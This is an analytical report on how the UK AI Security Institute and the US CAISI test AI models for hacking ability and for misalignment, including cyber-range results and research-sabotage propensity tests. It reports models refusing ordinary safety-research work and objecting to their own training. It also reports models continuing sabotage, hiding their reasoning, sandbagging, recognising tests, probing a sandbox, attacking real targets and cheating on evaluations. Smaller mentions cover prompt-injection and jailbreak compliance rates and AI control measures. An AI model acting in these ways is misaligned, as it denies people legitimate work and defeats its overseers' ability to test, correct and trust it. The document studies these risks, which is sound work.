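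Barnett and Thiergart, however, attribute these limits to the state of the science rather than to organizational habits, and they think more thorough testing of the present kind cannot overcome them. If they are right, the competency trap lies in neglecting research that might produce better methods, not in failing to practise propensity tests, which are not a superior routine.

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, objects that the new mission covers only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compares this to worrying only about who is flying an airplane and ignoring whether it is safe. AISI did not narrow its work that far. A month after the renaming, it was hiring researchers to work on both loss of control and misuse, according to its *How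 we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, CSIS intern Carter Musheno writes that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment. This supports the premise that nothing forces people to notice the difference between the two, although Musheno cites no survey. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges that its proposal mainly addresses misuse and that capability tests alone may reveal little about a deceptive model.

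None of these authors mentions competency traps. Applying the theory to AI oversight is an inference from studies of other organizations, and nobody seems to have tested it on this kind of agency.

### A network to break into

AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed the hardest of them.

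Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). They consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defense agency, gave the network stronger security controls than the April range, and deliberately left no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still got in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

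Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the model's true rate were below about 78 percent, such a run would happen less than one time in twenty. It is less clear how far the result extends, because AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In April, AISI also noted that models in its earlier ranges were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended business.

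Failures on capability tests are much harder to interpret than successes. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. So GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that AISI did not get it through the network, but somebody else might.

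A run takes hours, but the range took months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. Once every new model can solve a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is better, and somebody has to build a harder one. The parts can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one testing company, asked for a harder security benchmark, expected to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each unpublished software flaw it needed.

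The expense does not prevent a competency trap and may encourage one. Each result gives the builders of cyber ranges an obvious next task, and they get better at the work by doing it. Kasper's engineers had the same experience for five years as they made contact aligners print finer and finer patterns.

### A chance to sabotage research

AI companies use their own models to help with AI safety research. A misaligned model could deliberately do this work badly, for example by putting a subtle bug in a program that monitors other models. In November 2025, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described a propensity test for this kind of sabotage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain how the test works in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

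The testers tell a model that it is a coding assistant working inside Anthropic and give it a research task. They might ask it to write training examples that will make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The model could sabotage this task by writing examples that teach nothing. A second model plays the user and invents the response to every command, so that the first model appears to be working on a real computer system.

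Each scenario combines four choices:

- the purpose of the research, which may be to change a model's values or just to improve its math
- the task, such as writing training data, summarizing experiments or choosing a monitoring system
- whether the research will change the model under test or some other model
- whether the model works alone or with a user

Another AI model then grades the transcripts, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and people review transcripts it flags.

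Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. The grader flagged a few transcripts, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for imperfect work. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out that some of the imperfect work was deliberate, but thought the models had probably misunderstood the task.

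AISI had expanded the test to 297 scenarios by April 2026, when it published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It had also added a second test, in which the model takes over work from an AI that has already begun to sabotage it. The model can report and correct the damage or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Started sabotage by itself | Actively continued sabotage |
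|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing, and AISI does not know why. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its private reasoning conflicted with what it told the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

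AISI's continuation test can distinguish between models that all score zero on the original test. Its results are less directly relevant, though, because the situation is artificial. Such a situation could arise if one model took over another's work, but nobody knows whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

### How the two tests differ

| | Cyber range | Research-sabotage test |
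|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model break into this network? | Will the model do this research badly on purpose? |
| Measure | How often the model gets in | How often reviewers confirm deliberate bad work |
| Feedback | A successful attack is plain within hours | Scores can come quickly, but an error in them may stay hidden |
| Adversary | A person using the model | The model |
| What a clean result proves | These testers could not get the model into this network | The model did not visibly sabotage these tasks under these conditions |

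The cyber range has a clear end point, and someone who doesn't know how the model broke in can still see that it did. Deliberately poor research can look just like honest mistakes. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what good work on that problem would have been and whether the model could have produced it.

About five months passed between AISI's first and second published sabotage results, roughly as long as it took to build Zero Energy. The usual claim that misalignment work gives slower results is therefore slightly misleading, because the slow part is finding out whether the test works. If AISI wrongly cleared a model, it might not find out until the model did some damage, and perhaps not even then.

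Whether testers have an advantage depends on the adversary. They can have one over a criminal. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers may get a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further, and that this advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals the model. Testers may still fall short of a hostile government with large resources. They have no comparable advantage over the model itself, which may have information about its own abilities that the testers lack.

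A clean score also cannot rule out rare sabotage. If AISI had run each of its 297 scenarios once, and they were a fair sample of a company's real research, finding no sabotage would rule out a sabotage rate above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A company whose models did 10,000 research tasks a month could still have up to about 100 sabotaged tasks each month.

### When the model can tell it is a test

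A driving examiner can find out whether a candidate can park, but will find it much harder to learn whether the candidate speeds when alone, because the candidate knows the examiner is in the car. Testers face the same problem when a model recognizes a propensity test. They would see good behavior from both a well-aligned model and a misaligned one that knew they were watching.

A model's recognition that it is being tested does less harm to a capability test than to a sabotage test. If a model breaks into a network, it was able to break in, even if it recognized the test. But it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. CSIS describes an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research in which a model taking a chemistry test read in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions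 correctly. Recognition can therefore cast doubt on a model's failures in a capability test, but not on its successes. In a sabotage test, it casts doubt on the reassuring result, which is that the model did not commit sabotage.

The damage this does depends on how often the model recognizes the test. A hypothetical model sabotages 5 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and none of those it recognizes as tests. The table gives the chance that testers would see at least one case of sabotage in 297 scenarios.

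| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance of seeing any sabotage |
|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 14% |
| All | 0% |

A large set of scenarios can work quite well on a model that is often suspicious. It fails when the model almost always knows.

Souly and colleagues tried to measure this in two ways. One was to count how often a model raised the possibility of a test without being prompted. When the models could reason before acting, Sonnet 4.5 raised it in 36.3 percent of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. These figures cannot go directly into the table, because a model may mention a test in passing and then work as if the task were real, or recognize a test without saying so. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the testers could not see its reasoning.

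AISI also asked models to tell tests from real use. Signs of a test can come from the surroundings, such as a command that returns an obviously fake answer, or from the task itself. AISI removed most of the signs in the surroundings. It started with Petri, Anthropic's free tool for simulating such situations, and rebuilt the simulated workplace to copy the tools and habits of a real coding assistant. When AISI ran ordinary tasks through the new version, the best model could tell them from AISI's own everyday use of the assistant only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

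The tasks were a harder problem. A request to make an AI less attached to its own survival sounds like a test, and models could reliably identify the sabotage scenarios when asked. Souly and colleagues reply that this may not matter if models meet the same tasks in real use, because they would be just as suspicious there. That is a good answer for work that companies already give to models, but it helps less with high-stakes tasks that no model has yet done outside a test, which probably matter most. In April AISI reported that all four of the newer models could still tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

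Testers can check their methods on models they know to be misaligned. Anthropic's researchers trained three models to sabotage the company without hiding it, and mixed them with two ordinary ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the others. Someone guessing at random about each model would get all five right one time in 32. The result suggests that Anthropic's audit can catch a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. It offers little reassurance about one that does hide, since researchers would first have to build a convincing example to test the audit on.

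### What a refusal means

Refusals interfere with capability tests because a model that declines to attack a network may still be able to attack it, and a criminal might find a way around the refusal. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI therefore runs its cyber tests with some safety filters off. Companies need separate tests with the safeguards on, in which refusing a harmful request is the right result. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* sets out this distinction.

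AISI could not simply suppress refusals in the sabotage test, because refusing is part of how a model tends to behave. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sometimes they objected to the purpose of the research, saying, for example, that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thought this appropriate. They also sometimes said that a model should not take part in its own training without human approval. Telling them that the research would change another model made no overall difference, so self-protection was probably not the main reason.

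This also happened outside the test. When an AISI researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format the descriptions of these scenarios, it declined because the research involved deception.

An open refusal is not sabotage, because the user knows the work has not been done. Some of these refusals resemble what a careful employee might say. But a company can hardly use a research assistant that won't help make AI safer. AISI called it an improvement when Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused almost nothing.

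Refusals also make a clean result less informative, because a model that declines at the start never reaches the point where it could cheat. AISI's simulated user could rewind the conversation and try again. When a model was working alone and stopped without doing the task, the system prompted it to continue at least five times before rewinding. Some models began the work after two or three reminders. The April result is more informative than the November one partly because the two newest models did nearly all of the tasks.

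### Skills that carry over

Much of what AISI has learned from cyber testing is useful for misalignment, as the idea of absorptive capacity would suggest.

The simplest example is software. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a platform for running tests on AI models, and it has since added tools for isolating models and analyzing their transcripts. Testers can use this software to study both what a model can do and what it tends to do. The sabotage test still needed many new components, including the simulated workplace.

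Reading transcripts is a more valuable skill. Cyber testers read an agent's record of a task, which can be very long, to find out how the model succeeded or where it got stuck. Someone who does this every week will notice when a model does something nobody asked for. AISI's staff, for example, found cheating in every one of their cyber evaluations.

Good relations with AI companies help both kinds of test. Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It also let AISI read the full reasoning of the models in the first sabotage study, which AISI could not do with GPT-5. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to maintain good relations with them. A record of competent cyber testing presumably makes a company more willing to give access.

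But the two kinds of test also compete for access. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with a usage limit. If an institute has five days with a model and spends four testing its hacking ability, it has one day left for all other tests.

Security habits carry over in a less obvious way. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organization was running it, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. A security engineer would want to close those leaks to protect the institute, and someone designing a propensity test would also want them closed, because a model that knows it is inside AISI has good reason to think it is being tested.

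The best argument for transfer is that some of the worst misalignment harms require hacking. A model that wanted to copy itself out of a company or disable its monitors would probably have to defeat the company's security first. As long as models could not do this, cyber tests gave limited reassurance about misalignment as well as misuse. The reassurance was limited because testers can miss abilities. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber skills.

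The December result makes that argument much harder to use for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Capability tests can still show that a company needs better security, but as models become better at hacking, more depends on what they are inclined to do. In the second part of its guide, CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both, but that the two risks can converge when the model acts by itself.

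Cyber expertise also helps in measuring that inclination. In September 2026, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on. This propensity test would be hard to build without people who understand such attacks, and its results show that propensity tests sometimes find problems.

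### Skills that have to be learned separately

An AI that sabotages a company's research needs no hacking skills, because the company has already given it access to the work. To catch it, testers have to judge its intentions from its behavior, which has more in common with psychology than with computer security.

Measuring tendencies also requires different methods from measuring abilities. A test of ability can assume that a model with more of the ability will do at least as well on any task, but more of a tendency can make a model better or worse. An assistant with too little caution deletes files without asking, and one with too much asks permission for everything. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that AI testing has concentrated on capabilities and lacked a proper mathematical model for tendencies. It adapts one from the theory behind educational and psychological tests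 and tries it on four tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions on subjects one does not understand.

A later paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends this work to more tendencies. It came from a team of AI researchers, psychologists, behavioral scientists and specialists in psychological measurement. Few of them would have had reason to join a team that builds cyber ranges, much as the NRC had little reason to hire psychologists before 1979.

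Defenses against misuse only partly protect against misalignment. AISI said in March 2025 that safeguards against misuse "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs." Developers generally design such safeguards on the assumption that the threat comes from outside and that the AI is on the defender's side. AISI's alternative is AI control, a young field in which researchers design safety measures to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Much of this work would be familiar to security specialists. The measures combine ordinary computer security with monitoring and human checks, and researchers test them by playing the part of a misaligned model.

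AISI expects control methods to stop working reliably once models become too capable for people to audit, so it also wants research on how to train models on tasks that people cannot judge and how to interpret what happens inside them. Cyber testers don't learn to do either by attacking simulated networks. Their skills are therefore most useful for studying unauthorized hacking, moderately useful for control, and least useful for the work that AISI thinks will matter most as models improve.

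The two kinds of testing also differ in timing. An institute concerned with misuse can reasonably test a model just before its public release. A misaligned model could do harm earlier, while its developers are training or using it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has made this point, according to Axios, and Barnett and Thiergart agree. OpenAI's listed precautions for GPT-6 Astra include an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. An outside institute that has organized its work around release dates would need earlier access to test models at that stage, however strong its technical skills.

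### Whether anyone would notice

AISI's researchers know that testing for misuse and testing for misalignment are different jobs. In a November 2025 post, they described testing for misalignment as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing capabilities, and in both rounds of sabotage results they openly described what the tests might have missed. The law of the instrument therefore describes these researchers poorly, whether or not it fits the people who fund them. Accidents can also make the difference clear. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

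An organization can know about the alternative and still fall into a competency trap if its familiar work keeps giving better results for the time and money spent. After the December result, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day. An official who reads that no model sabotaged any research has nothing comparable to act on, and cannot tell from that result alone whether the models were honest or recognized the test.

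## What the UK and US AI institutes have built expertise in

The British government made its AI institute responsible for both misuse and misalignment from the start, and the institute has built teams for both. In 2025 the US government told its own center to focus on demonstrable security risks, and the center has published almost nothing about misalignment. Learned skill may explain part of the British institute's record, but a political mandate and a very small budget explain the US center's record better than learned skill does.

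### A safety institute becomes a security institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. Its founding paper tasked it with minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The dangers the paper said it would test for included misuse, harm to society and loss of control. AISI reported having more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By 2026 it had recruited over 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

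Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said it reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would get a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

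Three days earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the US and UK had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. A British government that wanted to work with Washington therefore had a reason to prefer the word "security". But nothing shows that the speech caused the change of name, which officials had presumably planned for longer than three days.

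Kyle defended the change by saying that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The Center for AI Policy thought the new mission left out harms with no human culprit, which would include misalignment. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had dropped bias. His complaint has held up better, because AISI's next research agenda listed loss of control among its main risks but not bias.

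### What AISI could already do in May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six kinds of risk. Three concern people who use AI to hack, to commit other crimes or to misuse science. The fourth, autonomous systems, includes AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The other two are AI's influence on people and its effects on society. The institute also had three teams working on remedies. One studied safeguards against misuse. The other two, control and alignment, dealt with AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes.

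AISI's agenda therefore covered misalignment at length, but its work on misalignment was less advanced than its work on capabilities. Its cyber testers had already built more than 80 automated tests and had a method for combining cyber and AI expertise to test the limits of what a model could do. The autonomous-systems team also tested capabilities, with a set of 50 tasks that measured whether a model could copy itself across the internet. AISI listed tests of how far models are misaligned only under future research, where it expected to study tendencies such as self-preservation and subverting controls.

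Eighteen months after its launch, AISI had many ways to test what a model could do and few to test what it was inclined to do. A competency trap would produce this pattern, but so would sensible planning, because a model's inclinations matter little until it can act on them. AISI's next steps are better evidence. An organization in a trap would have kept refining its old tests without running the new ones it had planned, but AISI published its first sabotage results that November.

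The autonomous-systems team also borrowed methods from nuclear power and aviation. One was fault tree analysis, which Rasmussen's team had used for reactors and which traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Another, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for accidents that can happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. An institute that used only fault trees might repeat the NRC's difficulty with human behavior, because a model, unlike a valve, can react to its overseers. AISI's use of both methods suggests that its researchers knew this.

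Hiring is weaker evidence. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its jobs page, several of them only invitations to express interest. One was in the alignment team, leading work on the risks of AI agents, and there was one each in the red team, the chemical and biological team, and a Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team. The 2025 agenda described cyber and autonomous systems separately. Combining them could help people who study loss of control learn from people who know how hacking works. It could also let people from the more established field set the priorities, and a job advertisement cannot show which has happened.

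### Buying exploration from other fields

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to get outside specialists to do much of the exploring. Its plan, described in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, starts from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The team sketches this argument as if it were complete, then looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. It turns each gap into a problem that specialists in an existing academic field can understand, and pays some of them to work on it.

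The team's first example was debate, a training method in which AI systems argue and the winning strategy is supposed to be honesty. To rely on it, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when they play it well.
- The systems will behave in much the same way once in use.
- Being correct most of the time is safe enough.

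The second claim has a known gap, which is that a dishonest debater can sometimes quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent exponentially longer to find. If every extra step doubled the work of checking, a 40-step argument would take about a trillion times as much work to check as to read. Complexity theorists study how much work problems take to solve, so they can make progress on whether different rules could prevent this, even if they know little about AI safety.

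The fourth claim is difficult for a different reason, which is that a system's errors may be deliberate. A system that answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time gets a thousand answers wrong out of a million. If those errors fall at random, most will probably do little damage, but a sufficiently capable misaligned system might choose which thousand to get wrong. Standard learning theory assumes random errors, so the team wants theorists to work on deliberate ones.

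The alignment team organized research around safety cases partly to counter a tendency similar to Kaplan's law of the instrument. It wrote that when nobody can tell which problems matter most, researchers drift toward those that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable" and neglect the rest. A safety case is supposed to correct this by starting from what a developer would have to prove.

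The law of the instrument could still affect the plan. Complexity theorists will want a problem with exact definitions, and parts of alignment may not have any. A commenter made roughly this point about the plan's proposal for handling systematic human error, arguing that if researchers make the idea broad enough to cover the whole alignment problem, it becomes too hard to define first and apply later. Someone defending the plan replied that this was reasonable and described a narrower version, which assumes people are wrong about some unknown share of questions. The plan also combines theory with experiments on real models, which should limit the damage if the definitions are wrong.

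The money came through the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that by February 2026 the total was £27 million and 60 projects had won grants. That averages £450,000 per project. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. One winning team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems.

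The AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to attract newcomers. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* called for researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", and AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorted the open questions by academic discipline so that applicants could go straight to those in their own field. By contrast, contractors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1980s kept assigning reactor engineers to human-factors work.

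The grant sizes are also hard to reconcile with a competency trap. A single alignment project could receive up to £1 million, while AISI's Challenge Fund, which covers subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, offered at most £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

But paying for outside research does not by itself make an institute good at the subject. Its staff must be able to judge the results and use them, an ability Cohen and Levinthal called absorptive capacity. AISI's arrangement helps because its own alignment researchers can advise each project throughout and so get some practice. The funding is a second worry, because some of the funders make models that AISI tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders. AISI has not said how much of the total was its own.

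In February 2026 AISI promised to open applications for another round in the summer. By August it had replaced this with a notice that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. AISI has not withdrawn the first 60 grants or closed its alignment team, so it is too early to compare it to the NRC, which let most of its human-factors research lapse after about four years.

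There is also a respectable case for AISI to stop funding research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that technical staff are AISI's most critical asset and that it should not stretch them by becoming a research funder. Assessing proposals takes time that experts could spend on their own research. The paper suggests that AISI instead work with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, to help set research priorities in neglected areas, such as ways to verify claims about AI. That might work well if ARIA or someone else kept funding alignment. If nobody did, AISI would lose its main way of exploring subjects in which it has few staff.

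### Counting AISI's publications

AISI's list of blog posts provides a rough check on whether cyber work has displaced its other work. The list has 72 posts between 11 March 2025, a month after the institute changed its name, and 26 October 2026. The table classifies them based on their titles and one-sentence summaries. Posts mainly about hacking, weapons, crime or attacks on AI systems and their safeguards count as misuse and security. Posts mainly about models that act against people's intentions or escape their control, or about preventing this, count as misalignment. Everything else, including partnerships, statistics and persuasion, counts as other.

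| Main subject | March–December 2025 | January–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and security | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Other | 16 | 17 | 33 |

Both subjects grew at about the same rate. Only one of the 25 earlier posts on the list was mainly about loss of control, which means AISI began publishing regularly on misalignment after it dropped "Safety" from its name.

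The number of posts is a poor measure of effort, because a few paragraphs about a new partnership count as much as a study that took months. Three of the misalignment posts, two about sandboxes and one about self-copying, could fit in other categories, which would leave 15 under misalignment. AISI also withholds details of its work on dangerous science, so the table probably understates its work on misuse. At least two of the misalignment posts in 2026 exist only because of an incident in July, when AI agents attacked real targets during one of AISI's cyber tests.

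There are no public figures for AISI's spending or staff by team, or for how it divides its days of access to new models. AISI could be spending five times as much on cyber ranges as on propensity tests and still publish about the same number of posts on each. The posts can show that it still works on both subjects, but they can't show which one gets its best people.

### The American center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute at about the same time as the British one. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the US and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

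Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to write voluntary guidelines, make agreements with AI companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that did not include loss of control. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence.

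CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This gives it some of the Atomic Energy Commission's former double role of promoting an industry and looking for its faults. In CAISI's defense, it has no regulatory power, and companies may cooperate more readily with an office that is not trying to restrict them. The new administration also kept the part of the institute that tests models, though it could have abolished the whole institute.

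The center has since won support from both parties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish CAISI in law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, a name closer to that of the British institute.

CAISI's published evaluations follow its mandate closely. In the fall of 2025 it assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also counted how often the models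 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American ones.

None of these is a study of misalignment. An agent that obeys a stranger's planted instructions has a security flaw that somebody has to exploit. CAISI seems to have come closest in a late 2025 post on how models cheat in tests, for example by looking up the answers to hacking challenges online. Those models used means their testers did not intend, but CAISI treated this mainly as a problem for the accuracy of the scores.

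In July 2025, the White House gave CAISI one opportunity to work on controlling AI systems and interpreting what happens inside them. The administration's AI Action Plan proposed a research program on both subjects, led by the Defense Department's research agency with CAISI as a partner. CAISI has since published little of its own on either.

CAISI has had very little money for this work. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew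 an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

No one has run CAISI for long, either. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

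By then the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name came out of President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that the homeland security secretary paused during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights to correct a reporter who had said "AI". The new name is probably not evidence of what the center tests.

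A change in who gives the instructions could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The White House has also asked a separate task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Clayton may well take loss of control seriously, but his agencies have mostly dealt with hostile people and governments.

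### Mandate or learned skill

CAISI was not free to choose between misalignment work and cyber testing, so its record does not show a competency trap. The political officials overseeing it made that choice in June 2025, gave it too little money to do much else, and kept replacing its director. Better training in propensity tests would not change these constraints.

The word "demonstrable" in the mandate can still have the same effect as a competency trap, even though it seems like a sensible way to keep an office from chasing speculation. The main difficulty with misalignment is demonstrating it. An office that tests only for risks it can already demonstrate will never get the practice it needs to demonstrate others, however open-minded its staff are.

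AISI fits the competency trap better in its first eighteen months than later, when it built propensity tests under a name that critics had expected to discourage them. It built these tests despite its skill in cyber testing and ministers' emphasis on crime, probably partly because it had hired alignment researchers before it had much use for them, which Levinthal and March would call an inventory of knowledge.

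Politics has interfered with AISI too. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. It had nothing to test in those weeks, so someone counting only its tests might wrongly conclude that it was neglecting something.

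Mandates and skill are also hard to separate because each can shape the other. In early 2025 both institutes could show politicians results on hacking and biology, but little on misalignment. Politicians who wanted a focused institute may have picked the subjects it already seemed good at, though neither government gave this as a reason.

A mandate can cover both dangers. Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires those that develop the most advanced models to assess loss of control as well as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. But because this duty falls on the companies, the code does not ensure that any public body learns to check their work.

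The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to see what an institute does when its instructions change. Once ministers ask for work on misalignment, it should grow quickly if the mandate was the obstacle, but remain limited for some time if the obstacle was a lack of skill.

Britain may provide such a test. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also thought, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee it. The next day Burnham made human control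 of AI the central principle of his policy. He also said AISI would publish proposals for international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

AISI will be under strong pressure to put the same people on cyber work. Burnham made his announcement days after an attack on the government's pensions department. He said that AI had probably assisted the attack, and that there had been more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that money will go to AISI, or how much AISI will spend on finding out whether models do what people want.

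## The July 2026 cyber test that became an alignment case

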